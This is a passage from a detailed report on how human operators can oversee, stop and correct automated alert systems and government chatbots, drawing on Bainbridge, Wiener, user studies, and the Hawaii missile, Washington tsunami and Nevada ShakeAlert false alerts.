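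- Knowledge of how to change or stop it safely, including what else each control affects.

Suppose Ruth, a hydrologist with twenty years' experience, is on duty when branches jam a river gauge and the software sends 40,000 people an alert telling them to leave their homes. There has been no rain for a week, so she knows the river is very unlikely to have risen three metres. But nobody has told her that the software relies on a single gauge without comparing it with others, and she loses several minutes wondering whether it has detected a burst dam. She cancels the alert, but another goes out ten minutes later because the software repeats alerts while the reading stays high, which her screen doesn't show. Finally she shuts down the server, which also stops warnings for three other valleys. She should have excluded the faulty gauge, but she didn't know the software had that setting.

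Stopping a system safely usually takes less knowledge than repairing it. Ruth could have ended the false alarm without knowing anything about the branches if she'd had a clearly marked button that suspended alerts from one gauge. Somebody would still have had to go to the river to find the cause. But good design can reduce what an operator has to know to intervene.

Nobody is likely to know everything about a large system. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue that no single person can understand and oversee all its sensors, data and software. They contrast today's systems with the one Stanislav Petrov monitored for the Soviet air defence forces in 1983. When it indicated a nuclear attack, Petrov had 30 minutes to decide what to do, and because he understood the equipment's limits, he correctly judged that it was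 malfunctioning.

Operators can also be wrong to doubt a system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. Operators therefore need to know when the system is reliable as well as when it fails.

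### Why operators lose the knowledge they need

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can specify and leave operators the rest, including rare emergencies. Automation also takes over the routine work that used to keep operators in practice. When operators have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual but have had less practice.

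Bainbridge argues that people develop useful knowledge of a process only through use and feedback, and that knowledge they seldom use is harder to recall. Classroom theory without practical exercises does not replace that experience. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have. De-Arteaga and colleagues had the same worry about child-welfare workers who had never decided a case without a risk score.

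Operators lose knowledge of a system's current state much faster. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone suddenly called to an automated plant must either act on very little information or spend time finding out more. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so Bainbridge wants automatic systems to fail obviously. A chatbot could similarly hide a fault if current pages dropped out of its search index and it kept answering fluently from old ones.

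Operators get particularly little practice with emergency alerts. If Ruth's system sends two alerts a year and six officers share the duty equally, each handles one alert every three years on average. If one alert in five is false, each officer would see a false one about every fifteen years. A more accurate system would give them even less practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

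Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and did not test it on officials who inform the public. Still, some accidents fit it closely. The EDPS cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did not have enough training to fly manually in those conditions and failed to recognise a stall. All 228 people on board died. Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, whose growing capability makes reliable intervention harder. They propose measures to keep overseers mentally engaged during the work and to maintain their skills.

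### Machines that outrun their operators

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people might understand a machine's actions too late. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, draughts programs of his day could beat the person who programmed them. Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built, but if a machine works faster than they can follow, they may understand what it did only after it has finished.

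Wiener distinguished not knowing when to intervene from having no means of control. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but cannot stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, people may have a machine with a working off switch but "not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum production bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

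More frequent checks can often give operators of public information systems the knowledge they need to intervene. If a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day and an official reads a sample of its logs once a week, a new fault can affect up to 700,000 answers before she has a chance to see it. A daily check would cut the maximum to 100,000. Nobody has time to check earthquake alerts, so designers have to build the necessary knowledge into the software and its tests.

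### Training, simulators and specialists on call

Training is the obvious answer to the problem Bainbridge raised, and some recent evidence supports it. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

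In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and AI background, they estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, which may explain the gap. But the researchers did not assign training at random, and they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets also did much better in practice rounds, answering 77% correctly compared with the public's 52%. The researchers adjusted for these scores, but could not rule out other differences between people who choose a military academy and those who don't.

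The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which a person's first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change. The number of trials is close to what the design would produce if those trials were included.

The content of training matters as much as the amount. The EDPS recommends showing operators examples of the system's failures and teaching them how to respond. It cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. Timing may matter too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. An agency could show Ruth a jammed gauge in her first week, before a long run of correct alerts leads her to trust the software.

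Polish job centres show what can happen without such preparation. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it and may have known a lot about job-hunting, but the EDPS reports that they had insufficient training and no clear guidance on when or how to intervene. The software also presented its results in a way that made it hard to judge whether a category suited a particular person.

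Bainbridge preferred to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Where that was impractical, she recommended simulators. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but people can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one. An agency that issues alerts could easily feed old river data into a copy of its software, add a faulty reading and ask the duty officer to find and exclude the gauge that produced it. The copy must have no connection to the phone network.

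A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wants training to cover general strategies. Bainbridge also finds it ironic to teach operators to follow instructions when they are employed for their intelligence. Ruth should practise tracing an alert back to its data, because drills in which the cause is always a jammed gauge would not prepare her for a corrupted map.

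Agencies can also keep a specialist on call, such as the engineer who built the alert system. He knows about the setting that excludes a gauge, but when Ruth phones, he has not seen the readings or the alerts already sent. Bainbridge adds that a supervisor who never practises will lose his skills, as an operator does. Specialists should therefore take part in drills, and when they are called, the system should give them a short record of recent data, alerts and changes to settings. Support for this arrangement comes mainly from experience in industrial plants. Agencies could test it by measuring how long a specialist takes to diagnose a planted fault.

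### Explanations and confidence scores

Software can also explain its output, which might supply the missing knowledge. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 American adults, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a supposed chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

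| What Theta provided | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale while their accuracy fell. The explanations were arguments for the answer and did not necessarily reflect how a model had reached it.

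Sources worked better because they gave people something to check the answer against. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. Part of that gap may be because the people who clicked were more careful and might have done better anyway.

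These results suggest that an agency should show the public both explanations and sources, but show its own reviewers only the sources. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, the figures in the table imply that users would be right about 77% of the time with both and 71% with sources alone. But a reviewer's job is to catch the wrong answers, and sources alone worked better for those. The numbers would differ for a real service, because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot.

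Participants also did better when a wrong explanation contradicted itself: they were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% when it did not. For example, an explanation from Theta put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. If a model writes more consistently, its remaining errors could therefore be harder to spot.

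*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) also found that interfaces explaining an AI system's advice improved people's understanding and raised their trust, but made them rely on the system too much. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that written explanations misled people without AI experience into trusting a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience. But bar charts misled the experienced group 59.0% of the time.

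Professionals can be misled too. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Wrong advice with simple explanations made their choices significantly less accurate. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. The EDPS adds that explanations usually clarify routine decisions and may not reveal that a case is outside the system's limits, which is what Ruth most needed to know. But it also cites research suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias, so agencies should test an explanation before relying on it.

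Confidence scores address the system's limits more directly, and the EDPS recommends them. But an official learns from a low score only that she should be careful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI got only 46 right. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on those 46, but by 5.3 points on the 76 it got wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. An agency that sends uncertain cases to an official therefore also has to give her evidence from outside the system, such as a second gauge or the original guidance.

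People may also ignore information about reliability. In the aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues described some advisers, AI or human, as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets paid attention to the label, but the experiment does not show that labels improve decisions, because the label had no connection with whether the advice was right.

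*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they decided before seeing it, as in the Spanish experiments on judging defendants. However, they preferred designs that did not require them to decide first. Marta could record her own judgement of whether a page sells medicine before she sees the software's score. She would probably find this tedious, and an operator would not have time for it in an emergency.

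### The French duty to explain

In France, an authority that leaves an individual decision entirely to an algorithm must understand the algorithm well enough to explain it. The Constitutional Council ruled on this in June 2018, when it reviewed whether a new data protection law complied with the constitution. The law allowed agencies to make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. Its challengers argued that self-learning software might change its own rules, so that an agency would no longer know the basis of its decisions.

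The Council upheld the law because it had enough safeguards. An agency must state that an algorithm made the decision and, if the person affected asks, explain the algorithm's main features. If the agency cannot explain these features without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. The person can appeal, and the agency may not decide the appeal solely by algorithm. The algorithm may not use sensitive data.

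The Council also held that the authority must understand and control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain, clearly and in detail, how it was applied to the person. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation therefore cannot be the sole basis for a decision. The ruling still allows machine learning, including software that changes over time, as long as the authority checks and approves the changes.

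*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) notes that French law also requires agencies to disclose an algorithm's parameters and their weights, which makes neural networks hard to use for individual decisions without special explanation tools. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) likewise concludes that the ruling seems to limit the use of deep learning in French administration.

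A large language model could probably satisfy the rule on self-revision because its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while it answers questions. An agency could test each version before using it. But if the supplier replaced the model without asking, the agency would lose the control over changes that the Council requires.

The duty to explain is much harder to meet. An agency could give a claimant the instructions, the documents the model retrieved and the version that wrote the answer, but it could not say in detail why the model drew one conclusion from those documents rather than another. The model's own explanation would not be enough, because it may not describe how the model reached the answer. Recent models are also becoming harder to monitor. If the duty is read strictly, therefore, a language model could not be the sole basis for refusing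 a benefit. An agency might instead use one to extract facts from an application, have an official verify them, and then apply published rules.

The ruling would help Ruth or a chatbot user very little, because it concerns decisions about individuals. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* describes a later, broader ruling. A union wanted to know how universities used algorithms to select students, and the Council held that outsiders could obtain a report on the selection criteria and the extent to which an algorithm had applied them. A legislature could create a similar right to a report on how a government chatbot chooses its sources.

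### What the supplier knows and controls

An agency that buys a language model cannot get all four kinds of knowledge by training its own staff, because the supplier keeps some of the knowledge and some of the controls. Contracts differ, but when the model runs on the supplier's servers, the division is usually roughly as follows.

| | Agency | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Questions, retrieved pages and answers, if it records them | Requests to its servers, as far as the contract allows |
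| Settings | Instructions, search and guardrails around the model | Training, built-in refusals and updates to the model |
| Withdrawal | Can switch off its own service | Can withdraw the model from all its customers |

If GOV.UK Chat started refusing harmless questions about medicines, the Government Digital Service could look for a cause in its own instructions and guardrails. If it found none, it would have to ask Anthropic whether the model was responsible. The people who understood the benefit rules, the service and the model would be spread across at least two organisations. A contract could require the supplier to announce updates in advance, keep an old version available during tests and provide an engineer within an hour of a serious fault.

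A contract with a supplier cannot stop the supplier's government from intervening. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). A foreign ministry whose chatbot depended on one of those models would have had to replace the model or do without it for nearly three weeks. Its officials might have been unable to keep the chatbot running even if they understood it perfectly.

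A second supplier offers some protection, but the replacement model may respond to the same instructions differently. The agency would need to run its test questions on both models regularly, so that it knew the replacement's limits before it had to switch. It could also run a model with published weights on its own computers. The agency would then control the logs and updates, and no supplier could switch the model off remotely, but it would need engineers to operate and secure the system.

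Governments have trouble hiring engineers who know enough to intervene. The British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that about half of the digital and data posts the civil service advertised in 2024 went unfilled. In an earlier survey by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, 70% of the government bodies that responded said a lack of skills was a barrier to adopting AI. These figures cover digital work in general, so they don't show how many agencies lack someone who can stop or change a particular system. An agency can check whether its duty officer is able to do this by asking the officer, without warning, to suspend one faulty source on a test copy and restore the service.

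## Can a stop or a correction work in time?

An officer who can suspend a faulty source on a test copy may still be too late on the real system. The damage depends on how fast the system works and on three delays:

wrong outputs = wrong outputs per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes for the control to work)

If a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day and a new fault makes one in twenty wrong, it gives about 3.5 wrong answers a minute. Staff who take six hours to notice the fault and another ten minutes to switch the chatbot off will let through about 1,285 wrong answers. Switching it off in one minute would prevent 31 of them, while noticing the fault within one hour would prevent more than 1,000. An agency that runs a chatbot should therefore usually spend money on monitoring before it buys a faster switch.

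A broadcast alert goes to everyone at once. If Ruth's flood software sends a false evacuation order to 40,000 phones, stopping it a minute later prevents only repeats and late deliveries. She needs a check before the message goes out and, if a false one still gets through, a quick correction.

### Controls before an output takes effect

An approval hold, which puts a human in the loop, delays every correct output by the time it takes to reach the official plus the time she needs to read it. The delay might be one minute when she is at her desk and ten when she is asleep at home. Designers also have to decide what happens if she never responds. A draft order to remove a web page should lapse, but a flash flood warning should probably go out without her approval after a minute or two.

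Long chains of approval can be dangerous in a disaster. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reconstructed the alerts that officials sent during the 2018 Camp Fire in California. Rolling Stone's *Inside the Unregulated Patchwork* reports that bureaucracy and the chain of command slowed some of those alerts.

Two-person sign-off requires a second official to agree to an alert. This may add only seconds if both officials are in the same room and read the alert at the same time, but it can add many minutes if the second official has to be found at night. To keep their judgments independent, the software could have each official choose the hazard and the affected area separately, and hold the alert if their choices differ.

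A volume limit pauses a system that suddenly produces far more than usual. If Marta's regulator let its classifier block pages automatically, 2,000 orders a day would average about 83 an hour. A limit of 250 an hour would rarely affect normal work, and it would stop a broken classifier after 250 pages. For alerts, it makes more sense to count recipients, for example by requiring a second officer for any message to more than 100,000 phones. But a real catastrophe also triggers an unusual number of warnings, since one storm can flood twenty valleys in an hour. A limit on removals should therefore stop the system, but a limit on warnings should call an officer while the warnings continue.

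### Controls after an output takes effect

A stop control should let an operator halt one source, one region or the whole system, and clear any messages waiting in the queue. Anyone on duty could be allowed to stop removals, but restarting them should require someone who knows the cause of the fault. Stopping a warning system is riskier than stopping removals, so the same button should also call in staff to watch the gauges and send warnings by hand. These staff need a separate channel for sending warnings, since a fire or flood can destroy the power lines and phone masts that the usual channel depends on.

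Rollback restores an earlier version of a chatbot's instructions, a model or a threshold. It can take minutes if the agency has kept and tested the old version, but much longer if engineers have to rebuild it. It may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the old model. Rollback also changes only future outputs. If a bad update blocked 3,000 pages, the regulator needs a list of them, and every internet provider has to unblock them. Italy's Piracy Shield has been much slower to unblock addresses than to block them.

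Whichever of these controls it uses, the agency still has to send a correction to tell people that what they have already read is wrong. If it starts writing the correction only after the mistake, people may wait a long time for it.

### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

On January 13, 2018, an employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false ballistic missile warning to the whole state. The error was human, and the software executed his command.

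The agency had been practising for a missile attack. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks. It reports that the night supervisor chose to run an unannounced drill at the change of shift because responding would be difficult then. The day supervisor thought the drill was only for the departing night staff, so nobody was properly supervising the day officers when it began.

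The table combines Wiley's timeline with one from *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG). The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs IPAWS, the national platform that passes alerts to phones and broadcasters.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The night supervisor phones three day officers, pretending to be US Pacific Command. The recording includes "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill". |
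| 8:07 | One officer selects the live missile alert from a menu and clicks "yes" when the software asks if he is sure. |
| 8:08 | His own phone sounds the alert, and the room learns that the public has received it. |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false. |
| 8:10 | The agency confirms to Pacific Command that there is no missile. It also tells the Honolulu police. |
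| 8:12 | The agency cancels retransmission. |
| 8:13 | Staff start phoning counties and broadcasters, while calls from the public clog the agency's lines. |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat. |
| 8:24 | The governor shares the notice. He could not do so earlier because he did not know his Twitter password. |
| 8:26 | The agency calls FEMA for advice, and nobody answers. |
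| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss which type of message to use for a correction. |
| 8:30 | A second call reaches FEMA, and everyone agrees on the type within 45 seconds. |
| 8:31 | A deputy chief logs in and starts writing the correction. |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, television and radio. |

ABC7 reported that the officer who had sent the alert did not respond when told to cancel it, so a colleague took his mouse and sent the cancellation.

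The cancellation stopped network equipment from repeating the alert, so a phone that had been off at 8:07 would no longer receive it. It did not remove the message from phones that already had it or send an all-clear, so a family already sheltering in a bathroom heard nothing new. People who followed the agency online could learn at 8:20 that the alert was false, but anyone relying on the alert system had to wait until 8:45.

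The agency's director knew about the mistake by 8:09, so finding it took little of the 38 minutes. Fifteen minutes passed between the cancellation and the meeting about a correction. Choosing the message type took another four, and writing and sending the message took fourteen. With a prewritten correction and a rule to send it with every cancellation, the agency could have sent both at 8:12 and saved 33 minutes.

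The agency also had the legal authority to send a correction, and DHS OIG found that it did not need FEMA's approval. Officials told the inspectors that they knew this but thought it prudent to ask for advice because the original alert had been so serious. One official nevertheless wrote that the correction followed FEMA's "authorization", and FEMA asked him to change the word to "guidance". A written procedure could have prevented the confusion by stating whom to consult, for how long, and what to send if nobody answered.

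### Federal findings and reforms

Hawaii's procedures let one person send a missile alert to the entire state. McGinnis (2018), then a deputy bureau chief at the FCC, told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, since only the sender believed the threat was real. McGinnis also criticised the drill checklist for lacking a step to correct a false alert. The FCC's *Preliminary Report* (2018) found this lack of preparation "largely responsible" for the delay in correcting the alert.

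The software made it easier to make a mistake. Officers used the same screen and login for tests and live alerts, and saw the same confirmation question for both. The text came from a stored template, so an officer could send it without reading it closely, and the confirmation screen did not show it again. Wiley contrasted this with common industry practice, in which officers choose the live system when they log in, or use different applications for tests and live alerts. Some products also mark tests with colours or watermarks.

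It is hard to know how much a better screen would have helped. The officer stated in writing that he had believed the attack was real. If so, he meant to send a live alert and would have clicked through any warning that it was live. But he refused to speak to the FCC, so its investigators could not rule out that he had picked the wrong template. A second officer could have caught either mistake.

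DHS OIG also found that FEMA did not require alert software to let users preview or cancel alerts. About 1,030 authorities could send alerts through FEMA's platform, using commercial products from 23 approved suppliers. FEMA had recommended preview and cancel features in 2015, but some suppliers ignored the advice, and a product needed only to write and send a correctly formatted message to be approved. When Monterey Park, California, accidentally sent a live message instead of a test, its software could not cancel it. Pennsylvania's software did not let officials preview a message.

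Training was also uneven. In 2017, Florida officials tried to send a child abduction alert to 54 counties without knowing that their software could reach only 31 at a time, so the other 23 did not receive it.

Hawaii's agency responded by requiring two qualified officers to validate every alert and test. It also suspended missile drills, wrote a correction template, required that supervisors be told of drills in advance, and asked its supplier to separate tests from live alerts. McGinnis expected the FCC's final report to recommend that agencies everywhere correct false alerts on the same systems that carried them, and that they use a second person for high-impact alerts. The second-person rule is narrower than Hawaii's and would delay ordinary warnings less. FEMA agreed to add the missing software functions and supplier training to its agreements with alerting authorities, and expected to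 finish by October 2019.

### False tsunami sirens in Washington

Washington State made similar mistakes almost nine years later, again without any AI. At 7:08 p.m. on November 29, 2026, a large earthquake struck near Alaska's Aleutian Islands. Six minutes later, the National Tsunami Warning Center issued a warning that did not cover Washington, though it was still assessing the danger to other coasts. Washington's warning centre then set off all 121 of the state's coastal tsunami sirens, according to The Sequim Post's *False Tsunami Alarm Exposes Gap in Washington's Emergency Warning Procedures* (2026).

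Residents drove toward higher ground and got stuck in traffic. One county's emergency line received more than 900 calls in 90 minutes. Clallam County's emergency staff learned of the alarm when they heard the sirens. The sheriff's office there posted an all-clear at 8:23 p.m., 69 minutes after the federal bulletin. The state acknowledged that it had a procedure for starting the sirens but none specifically for telling residents that the sirens were wrong. Investigators had found the same gap in Hawaii.

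Washington already expected at least two people to review each bulletin together. The state is still investigating whether that happened this time. A spokeswoman quoted in OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) said that well-meaning staff had "activated the sirens before fully understanding the warning". If two people did review the bulletin, they may have made the same mistake, because both would have been reading the same text in a hurry. In Hawaii, by contrast, the other officers had already understood that they were hearing a drill.

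Staff also had much more time than they used. A tsunami from Alaska takes at least three and a half hours to reach Washington, while one from the nearby Cascadia fault zone could arrive in 10 to 20 minutes (Nutting, 2026, *When the Sirens Are Not a Test*). Five minutes of careful reading would use a quarter to a half of the time before a local tsunami, but less than 3% of the time before a distant one. The state prioritizes starting the sirens quickly in either case. Software could instead compare the selected sirens with the area in the bulletin and prompt for another confirmation if they don't match.

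### An escalation procedure

Hawaii's unanswered call to FEMA shows why an agency has to decide in advance who acts next. A procedure for Ruth's flood alerts might start a timer when a gauge reading jumps by more than a metre with no rain and no similar rise at the next gauge, or when police at the river report that the water is low.

| Minutes since the trigger | Who has the case | What that person may do |
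|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Duty officer | Suspend the gauge, cancel the alert and send the prepared correction |
| 2 to 4 | Backup officer | The same |
| 4 to 6 | Regional watch centre | The same, under a written agreement |
| After 6 | Nobody has answered | The alert stands, and the software keeps calling all three |

In the last row, the alert stays in effect because leaving people on a dry hillside for another hour is usually better than calling them back into a flood. A system that removes web pages should instead stop issuing removal orders if nobody answers.

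If each person answers in time nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all three will miss the call once in a thousand cases. But the duty officer will miss one call in ten, which adds a delay of at least two minutes. Calling everyone at once would avoid that delay, though each might then leave the job to the others, as Gaube and colleagues found with two overseers in hiring. The software could assign the case to whoever accepts first and show that person's name to the others.

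A chatbot can have longer time limits and different triggers, such as a doubling of refused questions or three complaints about the same answer. The engineer on duty might have 30 minutes to respond and the model's supplier another hour. If neither responds in time, the service could show links to official pages until somebody finds the fault.

The procedure should limit how long anyone in the chain waits for advice. Hawaii's officials could have waited two minutes for FEMA's advice and then sent their own correction. They also needed a line that the public could not tie up, since Wiley found that their agency lacked effective backup links to the people it had to reach.

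The log should record when the fault began, when each person received and accepted the call, what data they saw, what they decided, when the control took effect and when the correction reached phones. These times show which delay to reduce first. FEMA logs every alert that passes through its platform, but DHS OIG found that it did not officially track mistakes. FEMA staff could report only that they rarely received requests for help with mistakes.

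Rehearsals can cause false alerts. Hawaii's false alert began with a drill and Monterey Park's with a test. In 2023, the earthquake app MyShake woke users at 3:19 a.m., seven hours before a planned test, because of a time zone mix-up, according to Graff (2025) in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*. McGinnis recommended practising in a closed environment such as FEMA's test lab.

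Hawaii had practised its missile drill for months, but each drill ended when an officer sent the test alert. A better drill would continue until a correction reached the test phones. In some drills, the duty officer should ignore the call to find out whether the backup officer answers.

### Seven seconds in Nevada

No such procedure could have stopped the false earthquake alert of December 4, 2025. At 8:07:09 a.m. Pacific time, ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's early warning system, issued its first message about a nonexistent magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. The system estimated that shaking would reach Carson City in about 7 seconds, Reno in 12 and South Lake Tahoe in 15, according to ShakeAlert's event summary (2025). People in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away, received phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on.

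Jeff McGuire, ShakeAlert's chief scientist, explained in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that the system is fully automated. Staff are on watch around the clock, but they checked the data only after the Nevada alert went out. The AI Incident Database lists AI as the main cause of the event, although ShakeAlert uses conventional seismological software.

ShakeAlert requires data from at least four sensors before it sends an alert, and for this false alert it had data from five. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes three of the false readings to malfunctioning communications between Reno and the data centres. The fourth came from a faulty seismometer, and the fifth from ordinary noise around an urban station. Software safeguards should have rejected these signals but "proved insufficient".

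Several stations add little protection if they fail together. If four stations each give a false reading one time in a thousand, and fail independently, all four would be wrong together one time in a trillion. But if three of them share a connection that fails one time in a thousand and corrupts all three, the chance rises to one in a million. A rule that required stations to use separate connections would therefore be safer than one that required only a certain number of stations.

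Accounts of the cancellation differ. FOX 5 DC reported that the USGS removed the event from its website "moments later", while KION (2025) put the cancellation "several minutes later". The reported delivery time also varies slightly, with the USGS giving it as 8:06 in a post on X that 2 News Nevada (2025) reproduced. These reports give no exact time for the cancellation, so they don't establish how quickly the staff on watch acted. As with Hawaii's first correction, many people who received the alert on their phones would not have seen the post or the website change.

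### Could a person have checked the earthquake alert?

A seismologist almost certainly could not have stopped or corrected the Carson City alert in time. They would have had to notice the alert, open the readings from five stations, recognise a communications fault and press a button, all within seven seconds, and people would have needed some of that time to take cover. Many people in Kahn and colleagues' experiment misidentified an aircraft even when they had ten seconds.

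A real earthquake can leave even less time. When a magnitude-5.7 earthquake struck about 63 km east of Carson City in December 2024, the first message came 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, according to ShakeAlert (2024). If shaking spreads at about 3.6 km a second, the rate implied by the 2025 estimates, it reached the city a second or two after the message.

People farther from a large earthquake can get more warning. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* examines a magnitude-7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, for which the system delivered about five million phone alerts. The longest possible warnings before potentially damaging shaking ranged from 5 to 55 seconds. A ten-second human check would have used up the whole warning in some places and almost a fifth of it where the warning was longest.

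At that speed, shaking from the falsely reported earthquake would have taken about 80 seconds to reach San Francisco. ShakeAlert predicted only weak shaking even in Sacramento, which is closer. The system could therefore have warned Carson City at once and held the more distant alerts for 20 seconds. In that time, software could have checked whether stations along the way were recording any movement. But some earthquakes grow after the first estimate, so a distant city may need those 20 seconds.

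More checks close to the epicentre would delay alerts considerably. The first, weaker waves travel at about 6 km a second, and the stations are about 20 km apart, so waiting for the next station could take around three seconds, nearly half of Carson City's warning. Graff reported that this was ShakeAlert's first false alert since it began public warnings in October 2019. Delaying every genuine alert by three seconds to prevent one mistake in six years would probably not be worthwhile.

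People can do more before an earthquake. After the false alert, staff temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert. Preliminary findings from the Nevada Seismological Laboratory pointed to a faulty power system at one station. If a technician had seen the faults developing a day earlier, she could have disconnected the stations then without delaying any warning. On-duty seismologists can also correct details afterwards. They had previously fixed exaggerated magnitudes immediately, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*.

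### When AI drafts the warning

Writing is one of the slower steps in sending an alert. Hawaii's official spent fourteen minutes preparing and sending a correction that was only two short sentences on a phone. Officials also write badly under pressure. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, includes a sample warning about a chemical leak that tells people to "initiate SIP protocols", where "SIP" stands for "shelter in place". A language model could change that to "stay indoors" within seconds.

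AI could also introduce a mistake that the official does not recognise. After Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where a sting jet, a narrow band of violent wind, might threaten the coast. He published the graphic, which was wrong. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) attributes the story to Laura Myers of the University of Alabama, who had heard it from a meteorologist.

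The manager had requested the graphic himself and could have rejected it, so this system had a human in the loop. But he seems to have lacked the meteorologist's expertise to check the forecast. A required second approval would have helped only if it came from someone with that expertise, since another emergency manager might have missed the same error.

Most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but Myers and most other experts believe that many staff already use it. A ban that people ignore may make checking worse, because an officer who has used a chatbot has a reason not to tell the colleague who reviews the message. An agency could instead permit a particular tool and require officers to label its drafts.

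AI systems can also mistake a drill for an emergency, as Hawaii's officer did. In July 2026, an AI-generated alert in a crime app reported a police training exercise in Waco, Texas, as a shooting involving an officer (Leh, 2026, *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*). The app was not a government system, so the police could only warn residents to verify such alerts.

Readers may not be suspicious enough to catch these errors. Texas Connect (2025), a University of Texas publication, reports on a multilingual AI bot for emergency messages. The researchers found that people often considered AI-generated messages more credible than messages written by people. This credibility is useful when a message is right, but it could make a wrong one more dangerous.

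Translation is particularly hard to supervise. An officer who reads only English cannot tell whether a Vietnamese version of "do not evacuate" is missing the word "not". Translating the message back with another model may reveal some errors, but the safest quick method is for human translators to prepare whole sentences in advance, with blanks for the place and time.

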